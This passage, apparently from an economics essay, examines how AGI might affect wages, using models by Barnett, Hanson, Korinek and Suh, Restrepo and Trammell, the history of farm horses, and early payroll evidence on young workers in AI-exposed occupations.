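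Barnett thinks AGI could bring it back, because machine workers can multiply much faster than people ever did. At first, these workers might run short of ordinary equipment. The world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a lot of planning and years of waiting for permits. But AGI could also help build railways and speed up research, so Barnett finds it plausible that wages will hold steady or rise for many years after companies start using AGI widely.

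He doesn't expect technology to keep improving forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, the same inputs would produce more than 10¹²⁹ times as much as they do now, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore eventually slow. If machines keep multiplying after that, land and energy become the limit, as farmland once was.

In the old Malthusian economy, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. Machines that can do the same work prevent this recovery by replacing the missing workers. Wages can then fall to the cost of running a machine, which Barnett argues could be less than a person needs to live. Even a machine that used as much energy as a human body would get more done, because it wouldn't get tired or lose concentration.

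A machine's earnings also have to cover the cost of building it. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, loses a tenth of that to wear each year and uses $500 worth of power, and its owner wants a 5% return. It then needs to earn $3,500 a year. If it does as much in an hour as a person but works 8,000 hours a year, that comes to about 44 cents an hour. Investors will keep adding robots as long as the robots earn more than this, so human pay for the same work would eventually fall toward 44 cents an hour.

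### How far would wages fall?

How quickly wages approach that level depends on how much the fixed factor matters. Barnett writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A is technology, L is the number of workers (human and machine), K is other capital, and W is land or anything else that investment can't expand. The exponents add up to one, and each equals the share of income that its input earns. If L and K both grow n-fold while W stays the same, wages change by a factor of n^(−c).

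Barnett doesn't put a number on c. Suppose the fixed factor earns 5% of income, which fits Trammell's observation that natural resources earn a fairly small share today. A thousandfold increase in workers and capital would then cut wages by about 29%, and a millionfold increase would halve them. Workers and capital would have to grow more than 10³⁶-fold to push a wage of $30 an hour down to 44 cents.

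These figures leave out technical progress, and a little of it would cancel the fall in wages. If workers and capital grow by 15% a year, they increase a thousandfold in about 50 years, and crowding lowers wages by only 0.7% a year. If productivity also rose by 1% a year, wages would be 16% higher after those 50 years.

But Barnett's formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so land keeps earning 5% of income however scarce it becomes. If land and the other inputs are gross complements, land's share rises as it gets scarcer, and each new machine then does more damage to wages than the last. An elasticity of 0.5 shows how much difference this makes. If today's output is 1, output after an n-fold increase in workers and capital is

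Y = 1 / (0.95/n + 0.05)

and wages change by a factor of (Y/n)². With n = 1,000, output is only 19.6 times as high as today, because it can never exceed 20 times today's level without more land. The wage falls to 0.04% of what it was. Here it takes only about 150 times as many workers and as much capital to bring $30 an hour down to 44 cents.

| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Wage after a thousandfold increase | Land's share of income | Wage after a millionfold increase | Land's share of income |
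|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% of today's | 0.5% | 90% of today's | 0.05% |
| 1 | 71% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 98% | almost nothing | almost 100% |

At 15% a year, a millionfold increase takes about a century, the longer of Barnett's two periods. Whether wages halve or fall almost to zero by then depends mostly on how easily other things can replace land and energy. Nobody has measured that for an economy so much larger than today's.

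The table measures wages in goods of all kinds, but an hour's work loses much more of its value when measured in land. In Barnett's formula, the amount of land an hour's pay can rent depends only on how much land there is per worker. If there are a thousand times as many workers, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land, however good technology has become. If five hours' pay rents an acre of farmland for a year today, renting that acre would then take 5,000 hours' pay, or about two and a half years of full-time work. People could still eat if machines could grow the same food on far less land, for instance in indoor farms many storeys high, but those farms would need a lot of energy.

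Barnett commented on Trammell's post that their conditions for falling wages are almost exactly the same, and that he finds them fairly plausible. Trammell replied that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett, because wages can fall even when land is plentiful if capital moves out of the tools workers use.

### When wages follow the price of computers

The economist Robin Hanson derived very low wages from a different argument decades earlier. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he announced a simple growth model with machines that could do human work, and he developed it in full in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

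At first, computers in the model are expensive and do only the few jobs they are best at. This makes people's work in the other jobs more valuable, so wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, wages begin to fall along with the price of computers. A computer that costs half as much to buy needs to earn only half as much to repay its buyer. Investors keep adding computers until each one, and each person doing the same work, earns only that lower amount.

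Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Wages then halve just as fast, so a wage of $30 an hour falls below $1 within a decade. Meanwhile, output grows by 45% a year, up from 4.3%, and the number of machine workers more than doubles annually. In *What the Future Holds*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan summarizes Hanson's view as a future in which intelligent machines vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people consume far more than they need to survive because they own capital.

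Wages fall so fast because computer prices do. If computer prices fell by 8% a year, as ordinary processor prices did in the years after 2008, wages would take about nine years to halve. A shortage of energy or materials could even slow the fall in wages for a while by keeping chips expensive. Hanson also allows for services that only people can provide. If those services keep earning 5% of output, wages rise with the economy again, though output takes 27 months to double instead of 18.

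### What happened to the horse

The economist Wassily Leontief thought something like this had already happened to horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important on farms until tractors replaced them all.

Earlier inventions had increased the demand for horses, as the economist Tim H describes in *Learning more from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A horse towing a canal barge can move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so some people expected canals to put horses out of work. Instead, cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways did take some work away from horses. Of the 29 coaches that ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one remained by 1833. But passengers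 and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Motor vehicles and tractors could eventually do almost everything a horse did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Tractors supplied about 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. In 1940, more than half of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals.

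Tim H uses a simplified example to show why comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul a ton of goods 5 miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul a ton 50 miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, and every acre it ploughs frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, enough to haul a ton another 10 miles. If hauling a ton earns 5 cents a mile, the horse is worth 50 cents a day to the farmer. If its food and care cost 60 cents a day, the farmer is better off selling it.

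Horses were replaced even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and as tractors spread, the cropland used to feed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. A commenter on Tim H's post found the fall in feed prices puzzling, because a horse's work would have to lose value even faster than its feed did. Tim H suspects the explanation is the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's own time. Government researchers estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year of caring for animals. Noah Smith adds in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that stables in cities took up land that had become more valuable for other purposes.

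The example of horses therefore supports only part of Barnett's argument. Horses did come to earn less than they cost to keep, but on farms this happened while land for growing feed was becoming more plentiful.

The horse population shrank mainly because breeders raised fewer foals. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio similar to one economists use to predict investment in factories. After inflation, a grown horse sold for less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and by about 1930 breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the population.

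Farm output per horse could have risen during these years even as tractors replaced horses. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tons of wheat with ten horses, or 100 tons per horse. If tractors replace eight of the horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises to 500 tons. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used the example to warn against reading too much into output per worker. Wages depend on how much one more worker would add to output, and that can fall while average output per worker rises.

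### Are people in a better position?

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives several reasons why AI might not do to people what engines did to horses. He argues that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in. An AI, by contrast, might match 1,000 programmers but only two economists. People could then take over some of the economics and free the AI for programming, so more AI would make people more productive. Tabarrok admits that this doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the value of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises.

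Commenters on *What About the Horses?* dispute its account of the horse. They point out that horses could find their own food, recover from injuries, reproduce and steer themselves, and that engines could do none of these things. One adds that an engine can be the better purchase for every task even if its advantage over the horse varies from task to task.

The history of the tractor supports the commenters. Early tractors could plough, but they couldn't work between rows of growing crops until a general-purpose model appeared in 1924, and they became much better at hauling after manufacturers introduced rubber tyres in 1932. Horses kept some jobs for years because tractors did them badly, then lost those jobs as tractors improved. If AI is uneven in the same way, its weaknesses may protect people only temporarily.

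The supply of machines can also grow much faster than the supply of people. A commenter estimates that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to raise a new human worker, but 20 minutes to start another AI worker. If machines become even slightly better value in some occupation, their owners can fill it with machines long before a new generation of people grows up.

Tabarrok's other arguments are stronger. People, unlike horses, can use new technology. New technology has made farmers much more productive even as food has become cheaper, and it could keep raising wages if the tools people use improve fast enough compared with machines that work alone. People can also own the machines and spend the profits on each other's work. Horses owned nothing, and most of the income from mechanised farming was spent on goods and services that horses couldn't provide.

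Leontief made a political version of this argument. He wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote, and he wanted governments to shorten the working week and support the incomes of people who lost work. So far the United States hasn't needed such measures to prevent mass unemployment. The unemployment rate passed 10% in 1982 but has generally been far lower since.

### More land, or a share of the rent

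Jason Crawford, who writes a newsletter about technological progress, replied to Barnett's article with *The future of humanity is in management* (2025). He asks why Barnett treats AI as extra labour when it could equally count as capital, which has raised wages throughout the industrial era. But robots count as capital in Trammell's models, and they can still lower wages.

Crawford also finds it absurd to worry about wages at the physical limits of technology. By then, he argues, people would have settled the galaxy and become practically immortal, and machines would meet their needs without effort. This is a good objection to Barnett's argument about the very distant future. It doesn't rule out wages falling below the cost of living within a century, because if machines multiply faster than technology improves, land could become scarce long before technology reaches its limits. But Barnett's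 point about 30,000 years of growth gives little reason to expect this so soon.

AGI might also increase the supply of usable land and energy. The tractor in effect added farmland by freeing tens of millions of acres that had fed animals. Machines could put power stations and data centres in deserts or at sea, where few people need the space. Suppose land and energy grew tenfold while workers and capital grew a thousandfold. With an elasticity of one, wages would fall by 21%, compared with 29% if land and energy stayed fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, wages would still fall by 97%, so land and energy would have to grow nearly as fast as the machines to prevent a steep fall. Trammell and Korinek think growth could be very fast for some time and then slow down as land or energy runs short.

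If land does become scarce, its owners will get richer. For example, an economy of 100 people might produce 100 units of output and pay 5 of them in rent. If workers and capital grow a thousandfold and the elasticity is one, output rises to about 70,800 units and rent to about 3,540. Shared equally among the original 100 people, the rent would give each about 35 times the old average income, which would easily make up for a 29% fall in wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, wages would almost vanish, but each person's share of the rent would still be about 19 times the old average income.

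But people who own no land would receive none of this, and would pay more for housing and food. A reader of Crawford's newsletter, The Roots of Progress, expects private landowners to charge as much as others can afford, and thinks the future will look more like Barnett's unless governments tax the value of land and share out the money. Such a tax doesn't reduce the supply of land, since the amount of land is fixed.

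Governments could also limit how much land and energy AI uses. Noah Smith thinks most would do this, or tax the owners of AI, rather than let people starve. His own examples show that markets can direct resources away from people who need them. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. Growing crops for sale may also have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late nineteenth century. India was then under British rule, and those who went hungry couldn't vote the government out.

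Limiting AI's use of land would keep some farmland available for food, and it would support wages if it also held down the number of machines. But society would lose everything the additional machines could have produced, whereas a land tax would allow that production and redistribute part of the gain. A country that set a limit alone might not make its food much cheaper, because its farmers could export to countries where machines had displaced farming.

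## What happens to wages on the way to full automation?

A shortage of land would hurt wages most after machines had multiplied many times over. People working today are more likely to live through an earlier period, when machines can do more and more tasks but not all of them. Machines have been taking over tasks for more than two centuries, and real wages have risen enormously in that time.

### Why earlier automation raised pay

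The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this by treating production as a collection of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers pay there. But the economy also produces more, and people spend part of the extra income on things that still take human work. This second effect is large only if the machine is much cheaper than the worker. A self-checkout till that costs a shop almost as much as a cashier removes a job and leaves hardly any savings to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

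In an essay he wrote before the one on horses, Tabarrok gives examples of automation that turned out much better for workers. The printing press took over the most laborious part of making a book, and readers wanted so many more books that the number of authors grew. When farms mechanised, families spent less on food and more on clothes and cars, which other people had to make. Electronic computers replaced the people who had done sums for a living but made secretaries, engineers and stock traders far more productive. In each case, the work left to people became more valuable because machines had made the rest cheap.

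Automation also created new tasks, because people had to build, run and repair the machines. Tabarrok adds that inventors have reason to look for new uses for displaced workers, because those workers are cheap to hire while machines are already used for more valuable work.

He expects AGI to follow the same pattern. Machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800, yet by his account labour has received 50–60% of income for at least 200 years. He blames the apparent fall in labour's share since the 1990s on statistics that miss benefits such as employers' health insurance. But the American figures that Autor and Kausik use include benefits and still show a fall of more than nine percentage points since 1987. Still, that fall is small compared with the share of tasks that machines have taken over since 1800.

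Tabarrok also argues that ordinary workers have already faced something like AGI. Population growth, cheaper transport and better communications made them compete with many millions of more capable people, yet their incomes rose. But the world's population has never grown by much more than 2% a year, which left time to build tools and houses for the additional people. Owners of AGI could add AI workers much faster.

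The main objection to his argument is that AGI could do the new tasks too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing from a student's face that she is lost. New occupations recombine such pieces. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI existed. Once machines can do every piece, they can do any job that combines them, including jobs nobody has invented yet.

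New tasks have therefore protected workers because machines couldn't do some parts of those tasks. New tasks could keep protecting workers as long as that remains true, so Tabarrok's evidence is much more relevant to the years before AGI than to the years after it.

### When labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers takes very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a lot. As computing improves, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking.

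In the model, the tasks are gross complements, so the economy needs some of each. A unit of capital, which can stand for one machine, does as much as one worker in any task that machines can do. If a is the share of tasks that machines can do, k is the number of machines per worker, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then

output per worker = 1 / (a²/k + (1 − a)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1 − a))²

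as long as people are scarcer than machines. With four machines per worker, this gives:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Real wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5 | 1 | 20% |

At first there are plenty of machines and few tasks for them, so each newly automated task raises output a lot, and wages rise with it. Later, people crowd into fewer tasks, and wages fall. When machines can do 80% of tasks, each human task has as many workers as each automated task has machines. An extra worker then adds no more output than an extra machine, even though the other 20% of tasks still need a person. If machines can do more than 80% of tasks, some people end up doing work that machines could do just as well.

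This threshold is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of machines per worker. With nine machines per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 90% of tasks. Wages can therefore collapse well before full automation, even if the last human tasks are weak links that hold back growth. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of only 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

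Building more machines can reverse the fall in wages. When machines can do 80% of tasks, doubling their number from four to eight per worker raises the wage from 1 to 2.8, and doubling it again to 16 raises the wage to 6.25. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which makes workers less scarce, and capital accumulation, which makes them scarcer.

### Who wins the race

If some human tasks are always too complex for machines, the result depends on speed. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. Their formulas then give the following long-run growth in wages:

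| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to 9%, faster automation is good for wages. Beyond that, wage growth is limited by how fast people can build machines, so even faster automation slows it down, although labour stays scarce up to 18%. At 12%, output grows by 18% a year and wages by only 12%, so the labour share shrinks towards zero while workers get rapidly richer. (Korinek and Suh's proposition gives a labour share of one for this case, which contradicts their own growth rates.)

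If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages fall to the value of what a machine produces, no matter how much people have saved. Korinek and Suh find such a limit plausible because the brain can do only a finite amount of computation.

The four simulated scenarios all start from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks and workers receive about 66% of income. The 20-year and 5-year scenarios come from the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

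| Scenario | What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
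| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. In the last scenario, wages recover because investors eventually build enough machines to make people scarce again in the tasks that remain. So a collapse in wages wouldn't prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

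The timing of the collapse in the 20-year scenario also matters for policy. Korinek and Suh calculate how a government would limit automation if it cared only about wage growth. It would allow automation to proceed freely for the first 14 years. After that it would hold automation back, and wages would keep growing exponentially. The lost output would be small at first, but society would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced.

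### How far would wages fall?

With Korinek and Suh's settings, the wage falls by 64%, from about 1.40 at the start to 0.5 after full automation. Trammell objects to this calculation because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of which parameter to hold fixed.

In the March 2024 version of their paper, full automation comes about instead through a rising share of tasks that machines can do. But the final wage still depends on how much capital it takes to replace one worker, which can't be determined from today's data. The model assumes exactly one unit, which gives the 64% fall. If the other settings are adjusted so that the economy starts with the same output, capital and labour share, wages fall by only 26% when it takes four units and by 86% when it takes a quarter of a unit. All three versions fit the starting point equally well, so the 64% is not a forecast.

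At least in this model, the direction of the wage change is more reliable than its size. Wages exceed the cost of the machines that could replace people only while labour is scarce, so they always fall by some amount when that scarcity ends.

Korinek and Suh's extensions change the outlook more than the choice of final wage does. When they add a fixed factor, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages collapse even in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25, although some tasks always need people. The fixed factor lowers the return on new machines, so investors stop adding them and automation outpaces capital accumulation.

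Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology makes both machines and people more productive. Wages can then start growing again after a collapse. In a version of the model where AI research accelerates itself strongly enough, wages grow without limit alongside output. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter in practice, but leave it to others to model them together.

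They also consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. Machines overtake the less skilled first, and those workers then earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead. A shrinking group of the most skilled workers can earn more and more. Highly trained workers have the most to lose when machines reach their level.

### Waiting for compute or for algorithms

Restrepo studies the same period with his model of people and compute, in which wages end up tied to the compute needed to copy human work. He compares two paths to full automation. In one, AI could already do the work, but there isn't enough compute to do it all. In the other, compute is plentiful, but each kind of work can be automated only after somebody finds an algorithm that can do it.

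If compute limits automation, the transition is gradual. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move to harder ones. A worker's pay may fall for a while during each move, at the same rate as the price of compute, but it never changes suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. Machines take over a worker's hardest task only when pay has risen to the cost of the compute that could do it. An employer then saves nothing by switching, so the switch doesn't cause a sudden drop in pay.

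If algorithms are the constraint, firms adopt each one as soon as it works. Employment in the task drops at once, and the wages of people with that skill can jump up or down. When an algorithm takes over the last task they can do, their wages always fall, because they have no other task to move to.

In the economy with office work and care work, if AI can copy both from the start and only compute is scarce, the wage stays at 0.5 until there are 100 units of compute, rises to 1 by 400 units, and stays there. If AI can't copy care work at first, the wage keeps rising past 1 as compute grows, then falls back to 1 when somebody finds an algorithm for it. If that discovery takes longer, care workers earn more before it and their wage falls further after it.

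The last workers whose jobs resist automation may therefore be very well paid just before their wages fall. By then everything else is cheap and plentiful, but the economy can't use it fully without the one thing only they can do. The same holds for Korinek and Suh's workers. In the formula above, with unlimited machines, the wage is 25 when machines can do 80% of tasks, 10,000 when they can do 99%, and 1 when they can do everything. High and rising pay in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that it is safe from automation. It may only mean that an algorithm that could do the work has become extremely valuable to whoever finds it.

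Even a sudden discovery can take time to affect pay if firms have to build computers to use it. Korinek and Suh examine a case in which machines suddenly become able to do many tasks, but the computers needed to do them haven't been built yet. People keep doing these tasks, and their wages fall as the new computers arrive. Once all these workers have moved to other tasks, more computers make everyone who is still needed more productive, and wages rise again.

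### What the labour market shows so far

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

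They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. In customer service, for example, their employment has stayed fairly stable or grown while young people's has fallen, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford.

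Firms created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The gap is largest where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, and found that employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower where this kind of use was one standard deviation higher. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where people used AI more to help with their own work.

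Pay has hardly responded to AI. Trends in base salaries differ little between jobs that are more and less exposed to it, and starting pay for young people shows no clear relation to exposure. Salaries may be slow to change, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in many of the exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. The gap isn't limited to technology firms, and occupations sensitive to interest rates don't explain it. Education might explain part of it. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a large national census survey, compared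 with 13 in the ADP data.

Remote work is harder to rule out, because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can do. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection for France and reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they take remote work into account, but Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, find that remote work explains much of the pattern.

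The 28% comes from *Generative AI*, research by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026. It finds that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the work than in others. The research covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

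A general slowdown in hiring makes it harder to tell how much of this is due to AI. In the ADP data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 in every age group, and in both the least and most exposed occupations. Young people suffer most from such a slowdown because they can't get a first job unless employers are hiring. Even so, young people's hiring rates have fallen further in exposed occupations than in others.

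### Why the evidence fits several futures

In the simulations, wages rise in the business-as-usual scenario and also rise for years in the 20-year scenario, so stable or growing pay in 2026 is compatible with both. Only the fastest scenarios include a wage collapse that people would notice within a few years of the start.

The models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo assume that everybody works at whatever wage the market offers, so falling demand for labour lowers pay. In the data so far, it has appeared mainly as fewer openings for beginners. That could be the start of a general fall in wages that isn't visible yet because salaries adjust slowly, or a temporary difficulty for people trying to enter a few occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their prospects barely affects the average.

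A sharp rise and then a drop in pay for some skill would help distinguish Restrepo's two transitions. The closest case in the ADP data is young software developers. Their pay grew somewhat faster than their older colleagues' after ChatGPT came out, and then the difference narrowed. But firms may have stopped hiring lower-paid young developers, which would increase the average even if nobody's pay rose.

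France's Treasury, DG Trésor, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms have adopted it only modestly and not for long. It adds that some companies blame AI for dismissals they make for other reasons. Genre and Parpais report that in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Over the next three years, firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderate loss of jobs, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right about prices, customers won't soon have the extra spending money that created work elsewhere after earlier waves of automation, though higher profits could still pay for some new work.

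Longer records have a different weakness, because they come from economies in which machines still need people, and full automation would change that. Using 66 years of American data that end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Autor and Kausik find that wages can rise as the labour share falls. At a given amount of capital per hour worked, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by about 2.4%. They find the reverse in eleven other rich countries, where the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021 and made wage growth about 6% lower than it would have been. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, reflect machines' dependence on people.

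## Will people pay for work because a person does it?

In the models so far, machines that can do a job limit what people can charge for it. That limit disappears if buyers care who does the work. In the Forethought essay, Trammell calls a good "human-intrinsic" if people value it partly because a person provides it. He argues that putting on a concert partly means employing human performers, even once robots can match their playing, including any imperfections audiences like. Machines could then never produce everything people want, so automation would never be complete. The share of total income going to workers would depend on how much people spent on such goods once machines had made everything else plentiful.

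### Better at the job, or simply a person

A patient may prefer a human nurse to a robot because the nurse lifts him more gently and notices sooner that he is in pain. He would no longer prefer a human if robots became better at both. Another patient may want a human nurse even if the robot is just as good, because he wants somebody with him who knows what it is like to be ill. Only the second preference makes nursing a human-intrinsic good. People are still better than robots at most nursing, so patients' choices today can't show how common that preference is.

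Daniel Susskind similarly distinguishes the outcome of a task from the process that leads to it, and chess is one of his examples. After losing to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether professional chess would still find sponsors. He hoped that a person and a computer playing together would beat a computer alone, but it's no longer clear that the person adds anything. Yet by 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship. Spectators enjoy seeing how far a human mind can go, even though machines play better.

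People can easily mistake wanting a task done for wanting a person to do it. Most customers of cashiers and accountants wanted to pay for their shopping or file a tax return, so self-service tills and software could replace the personal contact that many people had thought essential. Susskind thinks human work is safer where people want somebody to feel what they are going through, as a dying person might. AI can already recognise many emotions better than people can, but he sees no progress towards machines that feel them.

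Some people also believe that a person ought to make certain decisions, which is different from preferring human service. A defendant might prefer an AI judge that is faster and more consistent, and still think it wrong for a machine to send anyone to prison. Susskind also mentions firing weapons and making life-or-death medical decisions. One reason people give for this view is that only a human being can take responsibility for the result.

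Better machines would weaken people's preference for human work sooner than their moral objections to using machines. Susskind doubts that patients would insist on a human diagnosis no matter how accurate AI became. But someone who thinks a machine has no right to sentence criminals won't change their mind because its decisions improve. A moral objection is less secure if it depends on results. People who want human judges because human judges can explain their decisions would have to reconsider once AI explained its decisions better.

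Even a firm moral rule may protect few jobs. If the law required a judge to approve every sentence, but AI cut the judge's work on each case from ten hours to half an hour, a court with the same number of cases would need only a twentieth as many judges.

### How a mild preference could raise labour's share

Trammell uses a simple formula to show that even a weak preference for human work could matter a great deal. A person's satisfaction is

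10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of goods that machines provide, L is the quantity of human labour the person enjoys, and e is about 2.718. Machine goods can raise satisfaction almost to 10, while human labour can add at most 1. Nobody in this economy needs human labour to live well, and even the first unit of it isn't especially valuable.

The price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that a little more of it would bring. This is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for labour. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives total spending. Machines can multiply but the amount of human labour per person can't, so L stays at 1:

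| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of one more unit of machine goods | Value of one more unit of labour | Labour's share of spending | Machine goods that a unit of labour can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% | 810 |

When K is 5, for example, people spend about 0.34 (5 × 0.067) on machine goods and 0.37 on labour, so labour gets 52% of spending. Raising K from 5 to 10 doubles the quantity of machine goods but cuts their price to less than a hundredth of what it was. The real wage rises too, because the same work buys more and more machine goods.

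Labour's share falls from 29% when K is 0.1 to 9% when K is 1 before it starts to rise. So even if labour's share fell for decades, it could still recover later.

Labour's share eventually approaches 100% under any formula that limits the satisfaction machine goods can bring. If instead every doubling of machine goods added the same amount of satisfaction, their price would halve each time and labour's share would stay constant. Trammell expects machines to keep raising the limit by inventing new things to want, so he doubts labour's share will stay high in the long run.

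In the example, every worker provides something people value for its human touch. If only a tenth of them did, another unit of such work would be worth 0.90 instead of 0.37. The fees musicians or private tutors charge today are therefore a poor guide to what they could charge if millions of former office workers competed for the same customers.

### Why growth models leave this out

Most growth models treat output as a single quantity, some of which people consume while the rest becomes new machines. In these models, if making concerts always requires human labour, so does making robots. But hardly anyone cares whether a person built a robot. Economists who use these models therefore tend to conclude that production will eventually need no human labour, and that labour's share of income will fall to zero.

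Trammell uses separate equations for machines and consumption, so robots can build more robots without human help while people remain part of what consumers want to buy. If machine goods grew by 15% a year, like the robots in his earlier equation, they would increase from 1 unit per person to 10 in less than 17 years, and labour's share would rise from 9% to 99%. Oddly, the share would rise more slowly if building robots required people, because machine goods would take longer to become plentiful.

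The models also usually assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way, because this makes it much easier to add up what everyone buys. In Trammell's formula, human labour is a luxury, which means that people spend a larger share of their budget on it as they get richer. With 5 units of machine goods and 1 unit of labour per person, the formula gives these shares:

| Budget compared with the average | Share spent on human labour |
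|---|---|
| 38% or less | None |
| Half | 20% |
| Average | 52% |
| Double | 68% |
| Ten times | 81% |

The poorest people buy only machine goods, because those do more for them per dollar. A model that gives everybody the same budget shares can't predict that people will spend a larger share of their income on human work as they get richer.

### What people buy as they get richer

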